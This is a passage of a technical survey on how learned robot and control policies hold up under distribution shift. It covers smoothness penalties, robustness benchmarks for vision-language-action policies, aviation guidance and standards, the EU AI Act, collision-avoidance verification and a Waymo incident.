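Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain imitation avoids exponential growth if the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of states and the expert keeps the system stable. A designer who knows the dynamics can also avoid it by considering only policies that stabilise the system. The extra cost in use is then at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the imitation error, where C is a constant and ρ is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after each step, like |a| in the one-number policy. Lowering sensitivity reduces L, but it worsens the bound if it also brings ρ close to 1.

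### Which feature's shift does more harm?

The imitator in that example fails because it never learned how to respond to x₁. More generally, a policy can depend heavily on a feature and perform just as well when the feature shifts, if it has learned the dependence correctly. In *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023) use this idea to predict which shifts a model will withstand. One of their motivating examples is a four-legged robot that may encounter new payloads or terrain.

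Their theory covers predictions of the form f(x) + g(y), where x is a simple feature and y a complex one. Under certain conditions, training learns f more accurately than the whole sum. Let ν be the largest factor by which the shift raises the probability of any combination of x and y, and let ν_y be the same factor for y alone. Then

error after the shift ≤ 2 (ν × error in f + ν_y × total error in training)

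The usual bound is ν times the total training error. Suppose ν is 20 because x shifts a lot, ν_y is 2, the total error is 0.01, and the error in f is 0.0005. The usual bound is then 0.2, and the new bound is 0.06. The large shift in x does limited harm because the model has learned the dependence on x well.

The researchers tested the idea on a policy that controlled a simulated robot arm pushing a cube to a target. The policy was trained to imitate 1,000 expert runs and received the cube's mass and the damping of the arm's joints as inputs. To determine which feature was simpler, the researchers trained networks to predict the next state while only one feature varied. The mean squared error was 0.081 when mass varied and 0.237 when damping varied, so they considered mass simpler. They then widened the range of one feature at a time, and the policy's success rate fell less for mass than for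 damping.

The result fits the theory, but the evidence is thin. The prediction errors come from training data, although the researchers define simplicity using errors on new data. Comparing the two shifts also requires deciding how much extra mass is equivalent to a given amount of extra damping.

Feedback could also explain the result. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues point out that mass matters only while the arm touches the cube, whereas damping affects every movement. Errors in responding to damping can therefore build up over more steps, which the theory does not account for because it concerns single predictions.

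### Smoothness penalties

Some engineers lower a policy's sensitivity on purpose, because learned controllers often send motors rapidly oscillating commands that waste power and wear out hardware. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) propose a method called CAPS, which subtracts two penalties from the training objective J:

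J − λ_T · ‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖ − λ_S · ‖π(sₜ) − π(s̄)‖

The temporal penalty, with weight λ_T, is the change in action from one step to the next. The spatial penalty, with weight λ_S, is the change in action between the state sₜ and a random state s̄ close to it. It directly penalizes feature sensitivity when all the measured quantities change together.

For the policy u = −kx, both penalties favour a smaller k. Reducing k from 2 to 1.2 helps, because it cuts the worst-case deviation from 10e to 1.2e. Reducing it further slows the response. With exact observations, k = 1.2 removes a deviation in one step, k = 0.7 takes four steps to reduce it to less than a tenth, and k = 0.3 takes 22. If the penalty pushes k below 0.2, the loop becomes unstable.

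Mysore and colleagues found that ordinary training can produce overly aggressive policies. In a simple tracking task where the ideal action is proportional to the deviation, these policies switched almost entirely between two extreme actions. Policies trained with CAPS came much closer to the ideal.

They also trained drone controllers in simulation and flew them on a real quadrotor. The controllers had to match the rotation speeds the pilot requested. They compared CAPS with a hand-tuned conventional (PID) controller and with the best agent from Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller with an elaborate reward. In the last column, a lower score means smoother motor commands.

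| Controller | Tracking error in flight (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Smoothness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.30 |
| Temporal penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS (both penalties) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS used 79% less current than Neuroflight, but its tracking error was 79% higher. Mysore and colleagues considered that error acceptable for flight, and all ten of their CAPS agents could fly, while only a few Neuroflight agents could. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalties, because the two learned controllers also had different rewards. The conventional controller tracked best and used about a third of Neuroflight's current.

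The policies with only the spatial penalty had the worst tracking error, as expected if their response to deviations had become too weak. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarises the CAPS experiments as showing that the temporal penalty affected smoothness more. In the drone flights, however, the spatial penalty alone gave the smoother commands.

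The effect of CAPS on performance depends on the task. In simulation, it lowered the average reward on a pendulum task for three of four learning algorithms, which Mysore and colleagues attribute to agents reaching their goals more slowly. On a four-legged walking task, the average reward rose for all four algorithms, although the results varied widely between runs.

The two penalties also affect emergency responses differently. If a braking command rises from 0 to 1, the temporal penalties total 1 whether the rise takes one step or ten, but if the command switches between 0 and 1 at each of ten steps, they total 10. The temporal penalty therefore discourages oscillation and favours braking less, but it doesn't favour slow braking over fast braking. The spatial penalty discourages any policy that goes from no braking to full braking over a small change in the observed distance, even when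 an obstacle makes that the right response.

Smoothing the commands after they leave the network is riskier. Mysore and colleagues added several standard filters to the output of a well-trained policy on the simple tracking task. Two caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a complete loss of control. The network had trained without a filter, and a filter changes how the system responds to the network's commands, often by delaying them. In the one-number example, a one-step delay makes the policy with k = 1.2 unstable, although its sensitivity is unchanged.

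## Tests on simulated controllers and robots

Raising the gain of the one-number policy made it more robust to some shifts and less robust to others. Recent benchmarks test trained policies for such differences by running each frozen policy under many changed conditions. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 20 training methods on simulated tasks such as hopping, walking, opening a door and driving a racing car.

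### Robust training methods under growing shifts

Six of the 20 methods are standard, and the other 14 aim to produce robust policies. Some learn online, by acting in the simulator, and others learn offline, from a fixed set of recordings. Chen and colleagues tested the policies under 220 changed conditions, grouped into four levels of severity. In the walking tasks, for example, gravity is 10% stronger or weaker at the mildest level and 40% stronger or weaker at the most severe. On most tasks, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert or other well-trained policy scores about 100.

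The robust and standard methods both did worse as the shifts grew. The robust methods scored 10.3 points more than the standard ones at the mildest level, but only 5.1 points more at the most severe. These figures are averages over many conditions, so they don't measure worst-case performance.

Part of the advantage comes from the algorithms that the robust methods extend. Three offline methods that train on futures generated by a learned model scored 9.8 points more than the average standard method, but only 2.5 points more than the standard algorithm they all build on, and that smaller gain could be due to chance. The online methods had clearer gains over their base algorithms, averaging 5.5 points in one group and 6.6 in another. However, two of them trained for about 5 million steps, while their base algorithm trained for only 2 million.

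One online method, domain randomisation, varies the physics between training episodes, by up to 10% in the walking tasks. The mildest walking tests therefore stayed within its training conditions. Such methods should lose some of their advantage in the harsher tests.

Chen and colleagues also compared each method's results on a one-legged hopping robot with the kind of shift the method targets. Domain randomisation targets changes in dynamics, and ATLA-SA targets wrong observations. ATLA-SA trains the policy against an opponent that alters the observations, and adds Zhang and colleagues' penalty on changes in the policy's output. Among the online methods, each of these two did best on its own target. But domain randomisation also did best when actions were delayed, and ATLA-SA did best when actions were disturbed. The shift a method targets therefore doesn't fully predict which shifts it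 handles best.

Training for low sensitivity to observations thus gave the best protection when observations or actions were wrong, but not when the physics or the timing changed. This fits the earlier bounds, in which sensitivity limits the damage from wrong observations but has no direct effect on the damage from changed dynamics. The penalty may not be the only cause, though, because ATLA-SA also gives the policy a memory of the last 100 steps, which can help it recognise a persistent fault.

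Chen and colleagues applied several shifts at once to the strongest online method and the strongest offline method in two tasks. Changes in dynamics lowered the score more than any other single type of shift in both tasks. For the hopping robot, the next most harmful shift was a delay of one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds), which lowered the score by about two-thirds because a late correction lets the robot fall. For an arm that pushes an object to a target, the next most harmful shift was moving the target by 25 centimetres, which lowered the score by about a quarter. All the shifts together reduced both methods to less than half of their normal scores.

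This ranking depends heavily on the ranges. In the pushing task, the mass of the arm's links could vary from 0.03 to 32 times normal, and the damping of its joints could be up to 1,800 times normal. With ranges this wide, it is not surprising that dynamics came first. A narrower range might have put the moved target first instead.

The result also depends on which outcomes the score includes. In another test, a simulated arm had to open a drawer when friction, weights and delays were outside their training ranges. Policies from two methods each succeeded in 99.6% of episodes, but one kept the arm within its budget for joint-limit violations in 84% of episodes, while the other never did.

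### Blur and brightness

Chen and colleagues also tested a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. They further trained π0.5, a VLA model from the company Physical Intelligence, on demonstrations of two arms inserting a battery into a computer mouse. At the strongest setting in the simulator, the policy kept 95% of its normal performance under a change in gravity and 33% under blur.

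The blur changed only 13% of the image by their measure. A change in brightness altered the same frames seven times as much but barely reduced performance, probably because a brighter image still contains the edges that show exactly where the battery and its slot are, while blur removes them.

The size of an input change is therefore a poor guide to the damage it does, as in the goldfinch and pineapple example. A shift set that limits only the distance between images and includes this brightness change must also include other changes seven times as large as the blur, many of which destroy far more detail. Brightness changes can still harm some policies, and a slight increase made Korkmaz's adversarially trained agent collapse.

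"Performance" in the battery test means how closely the arms followed a recorded demonstration, so a robot that inserted the battery by a different route would lose points. But *RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast between blur and lighting when counting completed tasks. It tested GR00T N1.5, a VLA policy from NVIDIA, on four simulated household jobs: soaking a pan, rinsing a sink, stacking bowls and washing lettuce. The strongest blur cut the policy's success rate from 73.8% to zero, while dimming the lights to 40% of normal brightness cut it by only 2.5 percentage points.

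### Changed outcomes behind a steady success rate

Wang and colleagues ran each of 80 episodes 13 times, once under normal conditions and once under each of 12 shifts. The objects, their positions and the policy's random seed stayed the same across an episode's 13 runs, so the researchers could see which episodes' outcomes each shift changed.

| Shift | Successes lost | Successes gained | Outcomes changed, of 80 | Drop in success rate (points) |
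|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera turned by up to 2° | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Camera turned by up to 6° | 21 | 6 | 27 | 18.8 |
| Camera turned by up to 10° | 18 | 7 | 25 | 13.8 |
| Light at 40% | 10 | 8 | 18 | 2.5 |
| Robot starts about 10 cm and 10° out of place | 24 | 3 | 27 | 26.3 |
| Mildest blur | 22 | 7 | 29 | 18.8 |
| Strongest blur | 59 | 0 | 59 | 73.8 |

The success rate stayed the same when the camera was turned by up to two degrees, although 8 of the 80 outcomes changed. The policy would count as robust to this shift on an ordinary benchmark, and its average performance is robust, but it failed four episodes that it had completed before the camera was turned.

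The share of changed outcomes is a kind of sensitivity, measured at the end of the episode instead of at the policy's output. The success rate can't fall by more than this share, but a large share can come with a large loss or hardly any. Dimming the light changed 18 outcomes and lowered the success rate by 2.5 points, while moving the robot's starting position changed 27 and lowered it by 26.3 points.

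Some of these changes probably have little to do with light or cameras in particular. The policy fails about a quarter of its episodes under normal conditions, so it may only narrowly succeed in many of the others, where any small disturbance could change the outcome.

As in the driving models that Hashimoto and colleagues tested, the largest camera shift was not the most harmful, though the difference here was only four episodes. Equal losses can also come from different kinds of failure. The six-degree camera shift and the mildest blur each caused a loss of 18.8 points, but 19% of the policy's new failures came before the task's first milestone under the camera shift, compared with 36% under the blur. Under the strongest blur, all 59 new failures came before that milestone.

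These results all come from one policy. Wang and colleagues tried two others, but those completed only 1 and 2 of 40 episodes under normal conditions, too few to measure how much a shift lowers performance.

### Seven factors and ten robot policies

The most widely reported figures for VLA policies come from *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which varied seven factors one at a time in LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects. The table gives the average drop in success rate over the ten policies tested, calculated from their scores, and the success rate of one strong policy, OpenVLA-OFT, which completes 97.1% of the unchanged tasks.

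| Factor | What changes | Average loss (points) | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Distance, position and angle of the camera that films the scene | 62.1 | 59.7% |
| Robot | Starting angles of the arm's joints | 60.1 | 37.2% |
| Noise | Blur, fog and distorted glass | 39.8 | 76.7% |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a different place for the target | 29.7 | 77.1% |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 29.6 | 85.8% |
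| Language | Wording of the instruction | 25.3 | 81.5% |
| Background | Textures of the room and the table | 23.1 | 92.4% |

These averages don't show why a policy copes. OpenVLA-OFT has a second camera on the robot's wrist, which the camera shifts don't affect. A version without it succeeded in only 16.8% of the tasks with a shifted scene camera. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the images from both cameras, success fell to almost zero, but with only the scene camera black, three policies still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of tasks. As with the two sensors and one brake, the effect of removing one input depends on whether another can replace it.

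The layout tests show the opposite weakness. The output of several policies depended too little on the position of the target object, the one feature of the layout that should change it. Their success fell sharply when the object was in a new place, and Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had learned where it usually is. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene did little harm, which on its own would seem to show that the policies attend to the right object.

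Testing each factor separately also makes the policies look more robust than they are. Suppose a policy keeps 60% of its normal success rate when the camera is moved and 80% when noise is added. If the effects were independent, it would keep 48% under both. When Fei and colleagues tested pairs of shifts on OpenVLA-OFT, the policy consistently kept less than it would have if the effects were independent.

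Training on more varied demonstrations helps, mostly against the shifts they include. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations with changed cameras, lights, backgrounds, objects, wording and noise. Its success rate under camera shifts rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Under changes to the arm's starting position, which the new demonstrations did not include, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

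### Policies that ignore their instructions

OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 points when its instructions were reworded, even though some of the new wordings were very odd, such as "the flat surface used for holding food" for a plate. The small loss could mean that the policy understands language well, picks out a few keywords, or hardly uses the instruction at all. Fei and colleagues doubted the keyword explanation because some of their rewordings replaced the keywords too. They ran two more tests to distinguish between the other two explanations.

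| Change to the instruction | Should the robot act differently? | Result for OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Different words, same meaning | No | Success falls from 97.1% to 81.5% |
| No instruction | The task is no longer stated | Little change in one group of tasks, large fall in long tasks |
| Another object in the same scene | Yes | Success falls almost to zero |

In the last test, the instruction asks for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and only picking the sauce counts as a success. The robot usually carried out the original task anyway. If each scene in training comes with only one instruction, the policy can learn to choose the task from the image alone, without using the instruction. The CoinRun agent had the same fault when it ignored the coin.

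Fei and colleagues overstate their result when they write that the models tend to ignore language "completely". A policy that ignored every word would perform just as well after rewording, and OpenVLA-OFT also needed its instructions for the long tasks. Still, OpenVLA-OFT responds only weakly to words, which helps when only the wording changes but causes almost total failure when the task changes. A test that only rewords instructions can't distinguish a policy that understands them from one that ignores them.

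### Scores in 2026

Later models do much better on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) introduces a policy that also learns to predict future video and compares it with earlier models. The last column below gives the lowest of each model's seven factor scores, which is closer to a worst case than the overall rate.

| Model | Unchanged tasks | All shifted tasks | Worst factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 97.6% | 51.5% | 16.4% (camera) |
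| OpenVLA-OFT, joint training on all tasks | 97.6% | 67.9% | 21.7% (robot) |
| X-VLA | 98.1% | 71.4% | 23.4% (camera) |
| VLA-JEPA | 97.2% | 77.9% | 64.2% (camera) |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 82.2% | 63.3% (robot) |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 85.7% | 75.4% (camera) |
| ΔWAM | 98.2% | 87.8% | 58.4% (layout) |

All seven models have success rates within 1.6 points of one another on the unchanged tasks, but their success rates on their worst factors range from 16.4% to 75.4%. π0.5 has the lowest rate on the unchanged tasks and the highest on its worst factor. Success on the unchanged tasks is therefore almost no help in choosing between these models if the shifts matter.

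ΔWAM's overall score of 87.8% is doubtful. Weighting its seven factor scores by the number of tasks for each factor gives about 82.8%. The same calculation for π0.5 gives 85.6%, in line with its published score, which would put π0.5 ahead overall as well. Scores can also depend on who runs the test. An older model, π0, scored 53.6% overall in the original results and 69.4% in a rerun that *ΔWAM* lists beside them.

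A score for one factor also does not carry over to another benchmark. RoboTwin 2.0-Plus varies the same seven factors as LIBERO-Plus in tasks for two-armed robots. ΔWAM scores 91.3% there for layout, its weakest factor in LIBERO-Plus, but only 19.1% for camera shifts.

The language scores have risen to 85.6% for π0.5 and 91.2% for ΔWAM, but these come from reworded instructions, so they don't show that the newer models follow instructions. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested instruction following on a real robot arm. They trained π0.5 further on two tasks, rotating a carrot by 90 degrees and moving a banana back by 5 centimetres. It learned both almost perfectly but failed when told to rotate the banana, although it had seen the banana and practised the rotation.

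The demonstrations never showed whether the movement should depend on the verb or on the object. The failure therefore reflects the training data as well as the model, as it did with the maze agent that had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Still, people commonly adapt such models to a new job this way, with a few demonstrations of each task.

Tsagkas and colleagues got reliable transfer from a policy they designed, which receives the skill and the object as two separate phrases. A frozen vision model locates the object. During training, they hid the policy's more detailed visual input half the time so that it couldn't simply associate a carrot's appearance with rotating. They made the policy less sensitive to appearance so that it would be more sensitive to the instruction.

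### Penalising disagreement between camera views

*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that lower sensitivity can improve performance under a natural shift. If a camera moves but the robot and the objects stay where they are, the right movement stays the same. The researchers therefore rendered each simulated situation from two camera positions and trained π0.5 to give the same output for both.

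Let v₀ and v₁ be the policy's outputs for the two views, and u the output that matches the demonstration. Ordinary training on the pair reduces the average squared error of v₀ and v₁. The new method adds a penalty of λ‖v₁ − v₀‖². If m is the average of the two outputs and d is half their difference, the total is

loss = ‖m − u‖² + (1 + 4λ) ‖d‖²

Even with λ = 0, the loss penalises disagreement, because two outputs that both match the demonstration also match each other. The extra term only increases the weight on disagreement, to about 2.8 times its ordinary value in these experiments.

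| Training | Normal camera | Shifted camera |
|---|---|---|
| Images from the normal camera only | 91.1% | 16.8% |
| Paired views, no extra penalty | 93.6% | 79.8% |
| Paired views, penalty on disagreement | 94.2% | 87.2% |
| Penalty on disagreement between different situations | 50.8% | 25.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from showing the policy more camera positions, but the penalty adds another 7.4 points between the second and third rows, whose policies were trained on the same images for the same number of steps. This gain appeared in all three pairs of training runs, with 4,797 test episodes for each policy. The figures aren't comparable with other LIBERO-Plus scores because Huang and colleagues disabled the wrist camera throughout.

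In the last row, the penalty compares views of different situations, in which the robot should usually do different things. This pushes the policy towards making the same movement everywhere, and its performance collapses even with the normal camera. Reducing sensitivity helped only when the researchers knew that the right action was the same for both views. Too much weight on the penalty may also reduce performance. In preliminary runs with a simpler version of the method, success under shifted cameras fell from about 81% to 68% as λ rose to five times its chosen setting.

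The method lowers the policy's sensitivity to camera position, a meaningful attribute, and this may require the policy to respond strongly to many individual pixels. When the camera moves, a cup appears somewhere else in the image, and the policy has to respond to that change to reach for the same place on the table.

Huang and colleagues then removed some camera positions from training. The penalty still helped when they moved the camera further around the table, further away, or to a larger angle than in training. It hurt performance when they raised the camera by 15 degrees after training with a rise of only 8 degrees. With this narrower training, the penalty also lowered success with the normal camera. So the learned insensitivity extends beyond the training views in some directions but not others, and a developer would have to test which.

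### From simulation to real robots

The method also worked on a real robot. Huang and colleagues filmed demonstrations with three synchronised cameras, then tested the policies on three tasks: putting a battery in a box, closing a laptop and taking headphones off a stand. From the camera positions used in training, the policies with and without the penalty did about equally well, with 79 and 80 successes in 90 attempts. From three new positions, the penalty raised the number of successes from 48 to 67 out of 90. The headphones task remained difficult, with 14 successes in 30 attempts, because some views hid the thin band that the gripper had to grasp.

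In this case, a gain in simulation correctly predicted that performance would also improve on hardware. Other simulation results have predicted hardware performance poorly. In LIBERO-Plus, changing the lighting did not lower π0.5's score, and changing the background lowered it by only 2.3 points. The real-robot trials in *ΔWAM* include a task in which a two-armed robot moves ingredients in a given order. On this task, π0.5 made 73% of the possible progress under normal conditions, but only 10% under green light and 10% with a new tabletop background.

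Each of those figures is an average over only three attempts, so it is imprecise. Green light may also be a harsher change than most of the simulated ones, and the model's training differed between the tests. Still, the drop is large enough that a near-perfect score for "light" in a simulator is weak evidence of how the model would perform in a real kitchen.

Measurements on the real robot can show which simulated shifts are realistic. Chen and colleagues found in the logs of their battery-test robot that commands took effect after 83 milliseconds and contained errors of about 0.02 radians. Both values match the second of their four severity levels, so the first level is milder than the robot's actual delay and error, and the third and fourth are more severe.

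## Which notion deployed control systems need

Measurements from a real robot can help engineers choose which shifts to test, but they don't determine which kind of robustness a system needs before deployment. This question has three main answers.

### Three answers

One answer is that safety means worst-case performance over the operating domain, the stated range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. A collision-avoidance system for use in fog has to work in the thickest fog its domain allows, and good results in clear weather don't make up for a crash in fog. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control Barrier Function using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Chriat and Sun, 2023) applies this approach to robots and aircraft. Chriat and Sun point out that a set of shifted distributions allows harm in many more ways than a set of small perturbations around one value.

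The controller has to respect a safety constraint, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle. Because disturbances are random, the method requires the average over the worst few percent of cases, called the conditional value at risk, to be safe under the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball. A control barrier function then limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe region, and the limit tightens as the edge gets closer.

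Rare events make this requirement strict. Suppose a robot has 60 centimetres to spare on average over the worst 5% of its sensor errors, and a shift can move the errors by 5 centimetres on average. If all of that movement falls on the worst 5%, each of those errors moves by a metre, and the robot ends up 40 centimetres too close on average in those cases. The average over all cases changes by only 5 centimetres. Chriat and Sun tested their method only in simulation.

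A second answer is that engineers should concentrate on sensitivity, because they can measure it, bound it and trace its causes before deployment. The test needs only the network and a set of inputs. A failed test points to a particular sensor or part of the image, whereas a crash in a simulator shows only that something went wrong. Zhang and colleagues could often certify their Atari agents' actions, but in most tasks they could not certify the return. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), supports part of this argument. It notes that statistics can demonstrate that a system keeps its performance under varying conditions, but proving it takes formal analysis. It also notes that properties near a single input are the easiest to specify.

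The third answer is that likely natural shifts matter more than worst cases or gradients. Most controllers will encounter rain, dirt and worn parts but never a perturbation designed to defeat them. Korkmaz argues for testing natural changes in a 2023 study of rotated and brightened Atari screens. Guarding against unlikely conditions also worsens performance in ordinary ones, and Avery and colleagues object to shift sets that make policies too cautious. Wibowo and colleagues add that a claim of robustness should state which component changed and whether it changed before or during deployment.

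### Where the answers part

The three positions rest on different assumptions about the system, one of which concerns adversaries. Suppose that one input in a billion makes a policy fail, and that the policy makes 20 decisions per second. A single machine would meet such an input by chance about once in 19 months of continuous use, so its owner might reasonably ignore it. But an opponent who can find the input and present it can cause the failure at will. The number of machines also matters, because a fleet of 10,000 cars would meet the input by chance about every 83 minutes.

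Worst-case evaluation also requires someone to specify the set of possible shifts. Engineers can give ranges for a camera's angle, a robot's payload or a motor's delay, and a worst case over those ranges is meaningful. Nobody can list everything that might appear on a street, which strengthens the case for measuring feature sensitivity and monitoring the system in use.

The speed and stability of the loop also matter. A building's heating responds slowly, so the operator has time to notice a fault and small errors tend to fade. Good performance under likely shifts may be enough in that case. In a fast or unstable loop, an error can grow before anybody reacts. As stability margins show, a network's sensitivity alone isn't enough to predict whether the error will grow.

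People also disagree about what counts as harm. A cooling system that wastes energy for an hour can save the same amount later, so average energy use is the right measure. A collision can't be offset later, and tests can hardly establish that collisions are rare enough. After n independent tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing with the same confidence that a system fails in fewer than one encounter in a million therefore takes about three million encounters without a failure.

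If a control system can kill people, the requirement should cover the worst case for the whole control loop, over ranges of shifts chosen using knowledge of which shifts are likely. Feature sensitivity is evidence about whether the system meets that requirement. For a slow, stable system with no adversary and modest losses from failure, average performance under likely shifts is usually the better target.

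### EASA's guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for several kinds of evidence. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA first has developers define the learned component's operating domain through parameters and their ranges. The parameters can include the brightness and contrast of a camera image and the blur from vibration, and the range for one may depend on the value of another.

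Objective LM-12 concerns stability. Developers should check how fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise, affect the trained model's output throughout the operating domain, including its edges and corners. The size of the perturbations should be representative of that domain. Objective LM-13 concerns robustness in adverse conditions. Developers should test the model on cases such as snow and fog, cases outside the operating domain, and "adversarial" cases that don't come from the requirements but might disrupt the system. EASA considers formal methods promising here, but notes that they currently seem "limited to local evaluations".

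Both objectives concern the model alone. Developers repeat the two checks on the version that will run on the aircraft's hardware, but the suggested test cases for that version no longer include adversarial ones. They then test the component inside its subsystem, with representative connections to sensors. A good result under LM-13 is therefore not yet evidence about the closed loop's return.

EASA also asks for performance tests that cover every pair of domain parameters. This goes further than changing one factor at a time, which made the robot policies in LIBERO-Plus look more robust than they were. Ten parameters form 45 pairs but 120 groups of three, and tests of every pair could still miss a fault that occurs only under three unusual conditions at once.

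Another objective is to bound the difference between errors in development and errors in operation. The classical bound depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. With a VC dimension of 13,000, keeping the difference below five percentage points takes about 46 million training examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks. They also hold only if the data in operation come from the same distribution as the training data, so they don't protect against a shift.

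These texts are still guidance or proposals. EASA published the second issue of its concept paper in March 2024. It proposed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a third issue of the concept paper in June 2026, taking comments on the latter until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The second issue excludes models that keep learning in operation. The proposed third issue adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no person present.

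In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) objects that EASA gives little guidance on turning assumptions about a whole system into requirements for its learned part. The gap is serious because every later test depends on the ranges this step produces.

### The four properties in ISO/IEC 24029-2

ISO/IEC list four properties of a neural network:

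| Property | Meaning | What an assessor has to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | How far the output stays the same when inputs change | Network |
| Sensitivity | How far the output varies when inputs change | Network |
| Relevance | How much one input affects the output compared with the others | Network |
| Reachability | Whether the agent can get into certain states in a given environment | Network and environment |

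ISO/IEC's 2022 draft distinguishes stability, which means not responding when a change is noise, from sensitivity, which means responding when a change is informative. In the 2023 edition, the note under "sensitivity" describes a more sensitive network as less likely to respond to informative changes. This contradicts the definition directly above it and is probably a drafting mistake.

The standard recommends stability checks where the expected answer is known to stay similar. That excludes cases like CoinRun, where the policy failed because its output stayed stable when the coin was moved. Reachability is the closest to worst-case performance, since an assessor can use it to check whether two aircraft could ever get too near each other. However, it concerns whether the system can enter dangerous states, not how much return it loses.

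### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must make them as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. The article covers attacks, including adversarial examples, separately under cybersecurity. It sets no numerical threshold and doesn't define the set of distribution shifts a system must handle, so providers still have to decide which changes to test.

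No provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 if the systems are standalone and from 2 August 2028 if they are embedded in products. The National Law Review reports that the earlier date covers AI in critical infrastructure. That date would therefore apply to a learned safety component in a power grid. The delay gives standards bodies time to finish the standards that will explain how to comply.

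Many control systems fall under other rules. Aircraft and road vehicles belong to a group of products that the AI Act regulates mainly by amending existing safety laws. Those amendments apply from 27 July 2026, according to EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. EASA proposed its specifications in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group, and the European Commission must carry the high-risk requirements over into machinery law, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. Industrial robots will therefore be subject to similar requirements under machinery law.

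### Aircraft collision avoidance

The ACAS Xu system tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. An early prototype looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified flight hardware. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. Each network receives the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: no turn, a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn.

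*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked aircraft collision-avoidance networks with a method that either proves a property or finds a counterexample. Some properties were local, requiring a network to give the same advice for every input within a small distance of a chosen one. The method proved this around some points and found changed advice around others. Other properties covered whole regions of inputs, for instance that a network always advises a strong right turn when the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Such regions can be specified because the inputs are physical quantities with known ranges.

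None of these proofs establishes that the aircraft miss each other. Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other at 200 metres per second each, and only one has the system. Turning left and turning right are equally good. A steady turn at 3 degrees per second moves the equipped aircraft 150 metres sideways in 5.4 seconds. If the advice alternates between left and right every second, the same displacement takes about 29 seconds, so the aircraft must start more than 11 kilometres apart to achieve it before they meet. Each piece of advice is defensible by itself, and the output may be stable around most of the points along the way. The actual design reduces this danger by taking the previous advice into account.

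Verifying the whole loop requires following the consequences of each piece of advice. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, divided the possible situations into small cells. For each cell, they worked out all the advice the network might give and which cells the aircraft could reach next. If no sequence of reachable cells leads to a collision, the system is safe under the assumed limits on how the aircraft move. They proved safety for some networks modelled on the ACAS X family, but found that looser limits could allow unsafe encounters.

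In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from collisions to find situations that could lead to them. They rounded the network's inputs to keep the number of cases finite, and refined the rounding whenever the proof failed. Even assuming perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight, they found encounters in which the original networks let the aircraft collide.

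These networks came from research on an early prototype, so the result isn't about equipment in service, but it clearly shows the difference between the two notions. A local stability check can catch advice that flips because of a slightly wrong distance reading, and a check over a region can catch plainly wrong advice. A worst-case analysis of the control loop was required to find a sequence of turns that ends in a collision. But Bak and Tran considered a narrow set of shifts, and a proof of safety under the same assumptions would not have covered an intruder that turns.

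### A towed pickup truck in Phoenix

On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a pickup truck in Phoenix, Arizona. According to Waymo's account of the resulting recall (2024), a tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, at an angle across a turn lane and a traffic lane. The tow truck didn't stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo taxi hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo found that its software had mispredicted the pickup's movement because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions. It updated the fleet's software over the following weeks.

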